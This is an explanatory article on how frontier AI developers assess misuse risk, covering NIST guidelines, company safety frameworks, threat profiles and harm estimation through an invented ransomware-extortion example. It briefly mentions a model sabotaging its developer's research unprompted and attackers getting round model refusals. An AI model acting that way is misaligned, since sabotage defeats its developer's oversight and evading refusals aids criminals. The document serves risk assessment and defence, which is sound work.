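# Misuse risk assessment in frontier AI model documentation

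## What a misuse risk assessment is and where it is recorded

A misuse risk assessment is a written analysis of how people might deliberately use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause serious harm. Assessors try to determine who might do this, how they would do it, how much damage they would cause and how likely they are to succeed. They also judge how much the model adds to that likelihood, since a determined criminal has other tools. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, make these assessments before and after release and publish all or part of the results in several kinds of document.

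The US standards agency NIST's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), define misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. As is usual in engineering, "risk" here combines the probability of a harm with its size. An alarming capability may therefore add little misuse risk if nobody can exploit it, while writing fluent emails in any language, a dull capability, may add a good deal once thousands of fraudsters have it. The guidelines apply to marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the baseline risk without it.

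Misuse differs from the other dangers of AI because a person intends the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, as summarised by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose and a patient dies, that is an accident, which NIST does not count as misuse. If a model sabotages its developer's research without any human asking it to, that is misalignment, the field's term for a model acting against its developer's wishes. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, made the same distinction in a pilot report on sabotage, which excluded threats where intentional harm by humans plays a central role.

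Separating misuse from misalignment matters in practice because assessors judge the likelihood of misuse by studying people's motives, money, skill and patience, and the likelihood of misalignment by studying the model's tendencies. Some evidence serves both purposes, such as a test of how well a model finds flaws in software, and some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, discusses "deliberately engineered misalignment" in its chapter on misalignment, although a person would presumably supply the intent. NIST also distinguishes unauthorised access, where an intruder takes the model or breaks into the system that runs it, from unauthorised use, where someone with a legitimate account gets the model to break its rules. Both can lead to misuse, and a thief who runs a stolen copy avoids the developer's filters and account checks.

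### How the steps fit together

A misuse risk assessment begins with a threat profile, which describes one kind of misuse, including the actor, the chain of tasks, the model's contribution and the resulting harm. NIST recommends that developers write the first profiles before they train the model, drawing on proxy models, which are already released models of similar ability. Assessors use the profile to estimate the severity of the harm and the likelihood that the actor will cause it, then compare that likelihood with the baseline to estimate the model's share. Capability tests on the finished model then replace some of the guesses. If the model fails at the task on which the profile depends, the assessors lower the likelihood. Safeguards such as refusals, filters and account monitoring lower it further, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. Someone with authority compares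 the residual risk with the level the company tolerates, preferably leaving a margin for error, and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or wait. The record includes the decision and the reasoning behind it, and the assessors return to the profile if they find evidence of real misuse after release.

The example used for all of these steps is financially motivated groups that break into the computer networks of mid-sized companies and extort them. All the numbers in the example are invented.

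### The documents

A reader who wants the whole chain for one model usually has to piece it together from several publications.

| Document | Who writes it, and when | Main readers | Part of the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's leadership, as a standing policy with occasional revisions | Staff, regulators, the public | Which harms count as severe, and what level of ability calls for stronger safeguards |
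| System card (or model card) | The developer, at each model release | Users, customers, researchers | Tests, results and safeguards for one model |
| Risk report | In-house specialists, every few months | Board, staff, outside reviewers, the public | The argument from threats and evidence to an overall level of risk |
| Legally required transparency report | The developer, when a statute calls for it | Regulators, the public | A summary of the assessment in the law's own terms |

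The safety framework is the closest thing to a rulebook. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets four capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and a second lists what it recommends for the whole industry but does not commit to doing alone. Anyone who cites the framework as proof that Anthropic has a risk under control should check which column the cited text comes from.

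Frameworks also leave out a great deal of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says they address extreme risks, meaning severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The extortion of one company falls far short of that, though a model that helped a great many gangs at once might reach it. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offense. A threat's absence from one company's framework is therefore poor evidence that the threat is small.

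A system card covers one model, while a risk report covers the company's whole position, though the two share much of their content. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal models that pose markedly higher risks of certain kinds. For each threat, it must state the risk that remains after safeguards. It then gives an overall risk level and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. In-house specialists draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

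The August 2026 edition, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A system card is fixed on the day of release, so it cannot record a lapse that continues for eleven months afterwards. A periodic report can, and Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to review noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one.

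Legal duties now sit on top of these voluntary papers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, obliges frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out the reasoning: companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have enacted laws on similar lines, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. (NIST uses "transparency report" for a voluntary publication, so the name alone does not tell a reader whether a law stands behind it.)

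Statutory definitions of severe risk may differ from a company's own, and developers have responded by keeping separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to address Californian and European rules, it kept the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its practice. The law also makes breaking a commitment more serious. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing. The group presented this as a possible breach of state law, whereas under a purely voluntary framework it would have been an embarrassment.

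Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have caught. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and fraud. Such accounts provide evidence for an assessment by showing what some people attempt, but they omit any misuse the developer didn't notice.

### Where the method came from

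The practice of starting from the attacker comes from computer security and national security, where analysts have long used threat modelling to list systematically who might attack and how. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) pointed out that existing catalogues of attackers' methods dealt mainly with attacks on AI models, and proposed adding methods that use AI models to attack others. An extortion group's use of a chatbot to attack a logistics firm would be one of these added methods. They also recommended defence in depth, a principle established in nuclear safety, which means never relying on a single layer of protection.

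The practice of defining risk by the probability and severity of harm to people comes from safety standards in hazardous industries. These standards guide organisations through planning, then risk identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines each stage for frontier AI and finds that the established approach fits poorly at many points. Most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models, and some safety practices emerging at AI companies may undermine established ones.

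Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a beta version of its own, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's. These early policies worked mainly by requiring a given set of safeguards once a model reached a given level of ability.

US government guidance is more granular. NIST's AI Safety Institute released a first draft of its misuse guidelines in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft put more stress on marginal risk and added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, after comments from more than 70 experts. Most important for anyone writing documentation, the second draft calls for a list of threat profiles and a separate risk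 assessment for each one. Developers use capability thresholds to decide when to act, but in a threat profile they commit to an account of what might happen, which outsiders can dispute.

### Why misuse is hard to assess

Safety engineers can start from the intended use of a nuclear power station, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same system writes code, translates contracts and answers questions about chemistry, and people may misuse it in fields its developer never considered. Any list of threat profiles is therefore provisional, and a threat may be missing because nobody thought of it rather than because it doesn't exist. The developer also cannot simply remove the dangerous abilities, because they are often useful. For example, a company's security staff and the criminals extorting the company both want to find flaws in its software.

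Much of the harm also depends on things the model does not affect. NIST describes misuse as a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. An extortion group, for example, has to break into a network, find data it can use as leverage, frighten the victim into paying and collect the money without getting caught. If collecting the money is the bottleneck, a model that makes the break-in twice as fast may hardly change the number of successful extortions. For weapons, existing controls on physical materials may matter far more than anything a model can explain. This is a reason not to infer risk directly from a capability score, though it doesn't justify assuming that the other tasks will stop an attacker.

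Misuse risk is also hard to quantify because there are few past events to count. Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of records on pumps and valves. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that most risk estimates for frontier AI are qualitative, and that when developers do give numbers, these often come from consulting experts. The shortage of data is worst for the most severe harms, which have few or no precedents. Extortion happens often enough to leave a record, but even there the past is an uncertain guide because attackers adapt to safeguards.

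Better tests would help, but testers often cannot run the most realistic ones. They cannot synthesise a dangerous substance to see whether the instructions work, or break into an unwilling company to see whether it pays, so they use substitutes, which can overstate or understate the danger. A simple benchmark may suggest a danger that a more demanding exercise fails to confirm. Testers with less time, money or specialist knowledge than a real attacker may miss a danger that exists, and for weapons the relevant knowledge is scarce and closely guarded. NIST advises comparing the testers' resources with those of the threat actor and allowing for the difference when interpreting the results. For the extortion groups, that means comparing a week of testing by salaried staff with months of attempts by people who get paid only if they succeed.

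## Writing a threat profile

A threat profile is useful only if somebody could show that it is wrong. "Criminals may use the model for cybercrime" fails that test, because nobody could design an experiment to refute it or name the safeguard that would address it. NIST recommends that each profile identify the actors, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's abilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself. The glossary in the same guidelines divides the contents slightly differently and adds the mechanism by which the misuse does damage. Writers should include the mechanism, since weak profiles tend to leave it unexplained. Stating that a model can produce malicious code and that a hospital might close is much easier than listing the five or six things that have to happen in between.

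| Part | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Malicious users | A group of six that lives on extortion, rents its malware and cannot find new software flaws |
| Chain of tasks | Hacks the company | Six tasks, from choosing a victim to moving the money, with what each one requires |
| Relevance of the model | Helps with coding | Guides the group through an unfamiliar network, which only two members can now do; adds little to moving the money |
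| Harm | Serious damage | Ransom, lost sales and recovery costs at companies with 200 to 2,000 employees, in dollars |

### The actor

For chemical and biological misuse, NIST separates states, which often have teams of experts and specialised facilities, from non-state actors. It describes three examples of the latter: an organised violent group with several members, some funding and perhaps access to suitable facilities; an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a doctorate in a relevant branch of biology; and a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but little expertise and few resources.

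These labels are of little use to an assessor without more detail, and NIST suggests four dimensions to describe: scientific expertise, available time, the ability to obtain materials, and the ability to use AI models. Expertise includes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. Time includes outside pressure, so a group that expects arrest within a month has less room for failed attempts than a patient one. Writers most easily forget the ability to use models, which NIST defines to include building software tools around a model, training it further on private data, bypassing its safeguards, and stealing it. Two people with identical degrees may differ enormously on these dimensions, so "a PhD-level actor" is an incomplete entry.

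There are too many attackers on computer networks to profile individually, and they differ too much to treat as one group, so NIST sorts them by motive and sophistication, as security teams already do. The main division is between hackers associated with states and criminals who want money. Sophistication then separates groups with custom tools and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) from groups that use simpler methods of entry and off-the-shelf tools. Motive allows finer distinctions, such as between criminals who extort and criminals who steal designs, or between states that spy and states that sabotage. NIST also mentions politically motivated "hacktivists", individuals who simply want to cause harm, and businesses that sell exploits or access to networks already broken into. A model might help a seller break into a hundred networks without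 assisting the extortion group that buys the access, so a profile that names only the extortion group would miss the model's contribution.

A threat profile that doesn't name an actor can't support any claim about uplift, which is the improvement in an actor's performance from using the model. Uplift depends on the actor because an expert may learn nothing from instructions that would greatly help a novice. Profiles often omit the actor because capability tests measure models, and writers can easily record the result ("can find flaws in web applications") and assume that someone will exploit it.

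Because a profile names an actor, one capability may need several profiles. NIST's example is the automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways. Criminals would probably look for any company that is easy to attack and move on if a victim looks difficult, while a state may want one particular ministry and be willing to wait a year. The two face different defences and cause different harms, and the same model might save one of them a lot of money and the other a few weeks. A reasonable rule is to split a profile only when the difference between two actors would change an answer later in the assessment, which differences in nationality or gang name usually don't.

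Company frameworks are a poor guide to which actors deserve a profile. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), most of its members' cyber thresholds concern help for people with little skill. They seldom address advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups that can stay inside a network for months. Microsoft's highest tier is an exception because it covers help for experts attacking hardened targets. The argument for focusing on novices is that they are far more numerous and that experts gain less from advice they could have given themselves. But the Forum concedes that the skilled groups may be able to do the most harm, and a developer that writes one profile per threshold will often leave them out.

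### The chain of tasks

Writers can start a chain at either end or somewhere in between. To work forward, they start with what the model can do, or what its developer expects it to do, and ask who would want that capability. NIST follows this order, from anticipated capabilities to threat profiles. This method can identify misuse that nobody has yet attempted, but it also produces long lists, because a general-purpose model has thousands of abilities and it is possible to imagine a malicious user for almost any of them.

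Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes that the company must try to prevent. Staff, with outside experts where appropriate, name these outcomes and then look for causal pathways, called threat scenarios, that could be enough to produce each one. They use the scenarios to identify the capabilities a model would need, then design evaluations to find out whether a particular model could "substantially contribute". Meta argues that outcomes are a more durable starting point than capabilities, which change with each model.

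The framework's cyber entries show how the method links capabilities to outcomes. One outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from widespread fraud, extortion and scams. In the matching scenario, criminals automate finding victims, winning their trust and moving the money. Meta lists enabling capabilities that include software that runs tens of thousands of believable accounts and automated laundering that avoids banks' controls. A writer who started from a list of model capabilities might have missed laundering, because no standard test of a language model measures it.

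Working backward can miss harms that fall outside the chosen outcomes. Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. There must be a plausible causal pathway that testers can simulate, and the harm must be catastrophic. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Criminals already extort mid-sized companies, so that outcome is net new only if AI makes it much cheaper or more widespread. It may also fail the fourth criterion, since most companies recover. Meta says that other safety processes handle harms outside the criteria, but a developer without such processes would overlook them.

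The third approach follows the attack from beginning to end. Security teams call this sequence a kill chain, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends starting from catalogues that defenders have already compiled. The Cyber Kill Chain describes the stages of an attack in order, MITRE ATT&CK lists attackers' tactics and techniques, and STRIDE sorts threats into types. A writer who works through these stage by stage is less likely to skip the steps between "sends a deceptive email" and "steals the customer database". The catalogues are useful for recalling known steps but weaker on steps that only an AI model would make practical. They also have no full public equivalent for biological weapons, where much of the detail is sensitive.

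An assessor can use each of these approaches to correct mistakes made with the others, so there is little reason to choose just one. The assessor might work backward to decide which harms to profile, follow an attack chain to fill in the tasks, and then work forward from the model's newest abilities to see whether any task could now be done differently.

### Trees and other borrowed diagrams

A written chain shows only one path, but attackers usually have alternatives. Engineers who study failures in power stations and aircraft use fault trees to show alternative causes, and the method also works well for threat profiles. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes through two kinds of junction. An AND junction means that every cause below it must occur, while an OR junction means that any one of them is enough.

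Suppose the top event in the tree is "the company pays". An extortion group needs a way into the network AND leverage AND a way to collect. It might get in through a stolen password OR an unpatched program OR a deceived employee OR access bought from another criminal. Its leverage might be locked files OR stolen data, and it might collect through either of two payment channels. The tree then contains 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 complete routes. Engineers would call each route a minimal cut set, meaning a combination of causes that is enough to produce the top event, but not if any one of them is removed. A scenario that describes a single attack covers one of the sixteen routes. The developer doesn't need sixteen profiles, but it should know that a safeguard against deceptive emails blocks only four of the routes.

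An event tree works forward from something that has happened, such as a break-in, and branches at each later point where a defence may hold or fail. The branches might be whether anyone notices before the data leaves, whether the backups work, and whether the company refuses to pay. Each path ends in a different harm. A company with good backups may pay nothing and still see its employees' medical records published, yet under a profile that defines harm as ransom paid, the attack would count as a failure. Safety engineers sometimes join an event tree to a diagram of the event's causes and call the result a bow tie, with causes on the left, the event in the middle and consequences on the right.

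Both kinds of tree come from fields where parts fail by accident. Attackers such as extortion groups tend to look for the weakest point, so a branch that was rare last year may become the usual one after a safeguard blocks a neighbouring one. Trees are safe to use for finding missing routes, but assigning probabilities to the branches takes more care and belongs with quantitative risk models.

Games and exercises add information that diagrams leave out. The Forum suggests tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a multi-stage attack that combines AI with conventional techniques, and workshops that trace how a new capability might lead to a new method of attack. NIST also suggests wargaming with specialists. People who have to choose their next step with limited money and against an opponent notice practical obstacles that someone writing a profile alone would miss.

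### What the model contributes to each task

After writing down the chain of tasks, the writer asks what the model would change about each one. For many tasks the answer should be "nothing", and a profile in which the model helps with everything probably reflects enthusiasm rather than analysis. The most important tasks are the bottlenecks, which currently limit how much harm the actor can do. Suppose a scam operation sends a thousand messages a day but has enough staff to talk to only fifty of the people who reply. It would gain little from writing the opening messages faster, but a great deal from a model that could hold the conversations. Bottlenecks also shift. Once a model is handling the conversations, the operation may be limited by how quickly it can move the money.

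NIST's chemical and biological appendix sorts the obstacles into technical, operational and motivational barriers. Technical barriers are scientific difficulties, such as lacking expertise or being unable to work out why an experiment failed. Operational barriers include the need for facilities, equipment, money and staff, as well as suppliers' checks on their customers. A model can't supply a laboratory, but it might help an actor manage with fewer resources. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult, fear of being identified, and moral or political restraint.

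Motivational barriers rarely appear in test results, and a profile is one of the few places to record them. NIST points out that a model's help could make a complicated process look manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. Fewer collaborators means fewer people who might back out or inform the police. So a model could raise the risk by encouraging someone to begin, even if its technical advice were mediocre. It could also waste a would-be attacker's time by confidently giving wrong answers. Assessors have little evidence on the size of either effect.

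The barriers work in combination, so NIST advises assessors to consider them in sets. Operational barriers are often lower for cyberattacks, since the attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and some money rather than a laboratory. This is one reason to expect cyber capabilities to lead to harm faster than biological ones, though a shortage of skilled labour can limit a group as much as a shortage of equipment.

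For cyber misuse, NIST lists several further details to settle before anyone designs a test:

- How hard the task really is. "Finds vulnerabilities" covers both common flaws in websites and flaws in a well-defended operating system, and the two differ greatly in difficulty and in impact.
- How the actor would use the model. A person might ask it for advice at each step, or might give an AI agent a goal and leave it to work.
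- How reliable the model has to be. An attacker who can try a thousand inputs against a web page can tolerate a model that is usually wrong. An attacker with one chance against a closely watched network can't.
- Which defences the model would meet, including email filters and intrusion detection, and whether either side would adapt.
- What the actor's existing software already does, since criminals have automated parts of their work for years without AI.

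Once an entry specifies these points, it nearly determines which test is needed. For example, if the entry reads "The model guides a moderately skilled person through the network of an ordinary company, and may fail several times", the test needs a simulated network and a human participant, and a set of short programming puzzles would not be a substitute. The Forum suggests that companies make this link explicit by mapping each threat model to particular evaluations.

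The contribution may also come from many small gains rather than one large one. NIST groups such effects under automation, attainment and accessibility, which matter mainly for estimating likelihood. The Forum considers it an open question how to define uplift that accumulates across a population of novices, as opposed to uplift that lets a single actor carry out one very large attack. A profile should at least state which kind it describes, because the number of actors is decisive for the first and nearly irrelevant to the second.

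### The harm

The final part should identify who is harmed, how, and in what unit the assessors will measure the harm. The most common mistake is to list a capability as if it were a harm. "Automated discovery of zero-day flaws" is a capability, and it may reduce the number of successful attacks if defenders use it first. Harm occurs only when someone exploits a flaw and a company or hospital loses something as a result.

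Stating the mechanism also keeps the writer from attributing the worst outcome in a threat category to an actor with no motive to cause it. A group that wants a ransom has a reason to keep its victim in business, and it may avoid targets that would prompt a national police investigation. A profile that includes the shutdown of an electricity grid therefore needs either a different actor with a different motive or an account of how extortionists might cause the shutdown by accident. The accidental shutdown could still count as misuse, because NIST's definition requires the misuser to act deliberately but not to foresee all the damage.

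### Choosing which profiles to write

Developers cannot write a profile for every combination of actor, method and harm, so they need to justify which ones they select. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests starting with a set of representative scenarios that span different scales of harm. Assessors then judge each scenario by how severe it could be, how much the model would add to what the actor can already do, and how likely models are to overcome the relevant barriers within the assessment period. A severe scenario can rank low if the model adds little, as when it explains a process to a professional laboratory that can already carry it out.

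Past attacks are the obvious source of candidates for a threat profile. The Forum mentions the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, destructive software that spread through companies around the world in 2017. NIST notes that worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, account for several of the costliest attacks on record. But attacks become famous because they are dramatic, and the same few cases tend to come up in every workshop. A list made only from famous cases gives little attention to frequent, moderately sized crimes such as extortion, although a model may increase them more.

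Economic reasoning can identify threats that don't appear in the record of past attacks. NIST suggests looking for targets that criminals now ignore because an expert's time costs more than the victim would pay. If a model does most of the expert's work, those targets all become profitable at the same time. Small dental practices and village councils fit this description fairly well, though they don't feature in the history of major cyberattacks.

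A developer can also check its threat profiles against records of real misuse. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, for example, sorts its cases into seven areas: hacking, fraud, misuse of biology, surveillance, influence campaigns, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). The developer could explain why it left out any area its profiles omit. It should not use the comparison to set priorities, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new and says they are not typical.

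NIST asks developers to record the list of profiles, how they chose the profiles and judged the coverage adequate, and a plan for updating the list. Justifying the coverage is the difficult part, and it takes more than saying that experts attended a workshop. Developers could make a better argument with a grid of actor types and harm types, marking the combinations that have a profile and giving a reason for each blank. Some reasons will be good, such as that an existing profile has the same bottleneck and a more capable actor. Others will be that the developer had nobody who knew about the combination, which a reviewer would want to know. Meta admits in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

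Some gaps in a threat profile can be left unfilled. For chemical and biological risks, NIST says detailed profiles are mainly necessary when a model may advance the most dangerous capabilities available to malicious actors. In other cases, a comparison with a proxy model may be enough. A small developer whose model is clearly weaker than several models people have used for a year can reasonably rely on that comparison, as long as it discloses that it has done so.

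A plan for updating threat profiles needs to name the events that trigger an update, as well as set dates for review. Sensible triggers include a case of real misuse that fits no profile, a test result that rules out an assumed bottleneck, a new tool that changes how people can use the model, and a change in the defences that potential victims rely on. Meta holds periodic workshops to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and designs new assessments when it finds some. Without a new assessment, the company would know about a threat but not whether its model contributes to it.

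A small change in wording can greatly change the scope of a threat profile. The Forum's February 2026 report listed one of Meta's cyber outcomes as the automated compromise of a corporate network protected by best practice. Version 2 of Meta's framework refers instead to an environment whose security is typical of its class. Most companies fall short of best practice, so the new wording covers far more potential victims, and a model needs much less capability to meet it.

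### Anthropic's weapons thresholds as compressed profiles

Capability thresholds contain short threat profiles. Anthropic sets two for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for non-novel weapons covers AI systems that could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for novel weapons covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. With such a system, a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few leading specialists it would otherwise need.

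Each sentence names an actor, a contribution and a harm. The novel-weapons threshold also identifies a bottleneck, and its footnotes supply much of what a full profile would contain. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The specialists whom the model replaces might number in the hundreds worldwide. The harm is at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later improvements in models do not raise it.

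The short thresholds still leave out a good deal. Neither gives a motive or a time limit, or specifies which tasks the model would help with and by how much. Whoever applies the non-novel threshold must judge what "significantly" means. A reader could not tell from the sentence alone whether a model would cross the threshold if it explained every scientific step but did not help an actor obtain materials. Such questions belong in longer threat models, like those in Anthropic's risk reports, though a developer has good reason to withhold some of the detail. Meta likewise withholds the individual steps of its scenarios.

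Short wording can also leave out whole routes to harm. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold during 2026, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that a model replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that path. A model might, for example, help many moderately skilled people work together, or suggest an approach that needs no rare specialist. The criticism is a fair one to make of a threat profile. It is weaker against a threshold, which has to be narrow enough for testers to decide whether a model has crossed it, provided the developer keeps other profiles for the routes the threshold leaves out.

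The revision also changed the actor and the harm. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described a threat from "moderately resourced" actors, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and called the threat model inherently uncertain. The policy that took effect in July describes a well-resourced team and damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A better-resourced actor needs less help from the model, and a lower threshold for harm includes more scenarios. Anyone comparing the company's conclusions from the two periods would have to account for both changes before deciding whether the risk itself had changed.

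### The extortion example as a one-page profile

The profile below covers small groups that extort mid-sized companies. All its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Criminal groups of four to eight people who live on extortion. Two members can work inside a victim's network. None can find new software flaws. |
| Resources and time | About $50,000 a year for rented malware and stolen passwords. Up to six weeks on one victim, with several victims in progress at once. |
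| Access to the model | Ordinary paid accounts, some under false names. The group tries publicly known ways round refusals but cannot retrain or steal a model. |
| Victims | Companies with 200 to 2,000 employees, typical security and a small IT team. |
| Harm and mechanism | The company loses access to its files or fears their publication, stops work, and then pays or rebuilds. Losses in dollars cover ransom, lost sales and recovery. Exposed personal records are counted separately. |
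| Existing alternatives | Rented malware, ready-made phishing kits, translation software, older AI models. |
| Main assumption | Skilled labour inside the network limits the number of victims. |
| Reason for selection | The crime is frequent enough to leave data, and a small gain for each group could add up to a large loss. |
| Separate profiles | Sellers of network access; states that sabotage the same companies; novices working alone. |
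| Triggers for revision | A case in which an AI agent did most of the work inside a network; a marked change in how many victims pay; a new way of collecting ransoms. |

The chain of tasks needs its own table, because the model's contribution differs so much from one task to the next.

| Task | How the group does it now | What the model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | Reads public records and buys lists | Faster research on each company |
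| Get into the network | Uses a stolen password or a deceptive email | More convincing messages, tailored to the recipient |
| Explore the network and find valuable data | Two skilled members do it by hand; this is the main bottleneck | Advice at each step, or an agent that does part of the work |
| Lock or copy the data | Runs rented malware | Little |
| Negotiate | One member does it, in poor English | Fluent messages, and a demand based on the company's own accounts |
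| Collect and move the money | Pays a broker for the service | Little |

A reviewer can now challenge particular entries. According to the last row, for example, the model would add little, but Meta's fraud scenario includes automated laundering as a capability that AI might supply. The entry should change unless the writer has evidence that brokers would remain cheaper and safer. A reviewer can also challenge the main assumption. Interviews with investigators might show that groups break into more networks than they have time to exploit. Negotiation would then be the bottleneck, and the assessors would need to test a different ability.

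The profile does not include a probability or a total loss, which are estimated later. Leaving them out lets people agree on what they are estimating even if they disagree about how often such attacks will succeed.

### Is threat modelling mature enough to rely on?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research non-profit in Berkeley, supported the aims of NIST's first draft but doubted that developers could carry out its recommendations effectively. It argued that measurements may be too uncertain to guide action, perhaps for the foreseeable future, given the current understanding of AI systems and the state of threat modelling. It also feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security. In one of its examples, a model that fails to exploit one class of software flaw might still exploit another, especially if an attacker gave it the right documentation.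 A row in a profile that reads "little" could therefore be based on a test of the wrong capability.

NIST concedes much of this in its second draft, which describes the methods as nascent and says that organisations may be unable to imitate a malicious actor accurately. In a footnote, NIST adds that where the science is weak, following a practice may bring a developer closer to an objective without achieving it. NIST also asks developers to compare their past risk assessments with the real impact of proxy models, where they have the information. This resembles MIRI's proposal that developers keep a track record of their predictions about capabilities. Over several years, such comparisons could show whether threat modelling works.

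A more direct reply is that a developer can't avoid threat modelling by declining to write profiles, because anyone who picks a test for dangerous capabilities has already assumed something about who would use them and for what. Writing the assumption down lets outsiders find mistakes in it. This is a convincing defence of writing profiles, but it doesn't answer the worry about false security. A neat table may even make that problem worse by presenting guesses in the same way as facts. Noting the evidence and level of confidence beside each entry would help, as would Anthropic's practice of labelling a threat model as uncertain.

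The objection is also stronger for novel biological weapons than for extortion, because there are no past cases to check the profile against, which makes it closer to structured expert opinion. For such cases, MIRI advises that great uncertainty about a powerful model's capabilities may make a wide release inappropriate, since uncertainty is no reason to assume safety.

MIRI asked NIST to state, in the list of documents that developers should keep, exactly what each threat profile must contain. The second draft only partly meets this request. Its recommendations set out the four parts, but the matching documentation item is still only "a list of identified threat profiles", which a developer could satisfy with a list of headings.

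## Estimating the severity of the harm

The extortion profile lists who loses money but not how much. Assessors estimate the loss by assuming that an attack has succeeded, and they account for its likelihood separately. An assessor who lowers the damage estimate because the attack will probably fail, and later multiplies it by a low probability of success, counts the same doubt twice.

### What to count

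For chemical and biological misuse, NIST's list of harms includes illness and death, damage to animals, plants and the environment, harm to national or economic security, and wider social disruption. For cyber misuse, NIST separates direct losses from indirect ones, such as revenue lost while systems are down or customers' declining trust, and also counts everyone's spending on defence against attacks.

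Suppose a typical victim in the extortion example loses $1 million: $250,000 in ransom, $350,000 in recovery costs and $400,000 in lost sales. An assessor who counted only ransoms would put the harm at a quarter of its size. A strict account of society's losses, however, would leave out part of the ransom and part of the lost sales, because the ransom goes to the criminals and customers who can't place an order may go to a competitor. It is defensible to count either the victim's losses or society's, but the assessor has to choose one and keep to it. The extortion example counts the victim's losses.

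The $1 million excludes defence costs because they fall mostly on companies that nobody attacks. Dividing them among the year's attacks would make each attack look more expensive in years with fewer attacks, so they belong in the yearly total for this kind of crime. They still matter, because thousands of companies may buy new security software out of fear of a model, and that is a cost of the model even if no additional attack succeeds.

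### Harms with no natural price

Some harms are hard to express in money. The theft of medical records may distress patients for years, and a spy who copies a ministry's files may weaken a country without causing any measurable financial loss. For such harms, NIST suggests using a related price, such as what companies or governments already pay to prevent them, or a unit other than money. Where good data are lacking, assessors can combine independent estimates from several experts.

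Spending on prevention is a weak guide to harm because it depends on the payer's budget. A hospital that spends little on protecting its records may be poor, and its patients have as much to lose as those of a richer hospital. Measuring each kind of harm in its own unit avoids this problem but makes threats harder to compare. Deciding whether 40,000 exposed records are worse than a $3 million loss requires putting a value on a record. The extortion profile counts records separately, which leaves that decision to the people who use the assessment. If they need a single total, the assessor should also show the parts and the conversion rates.

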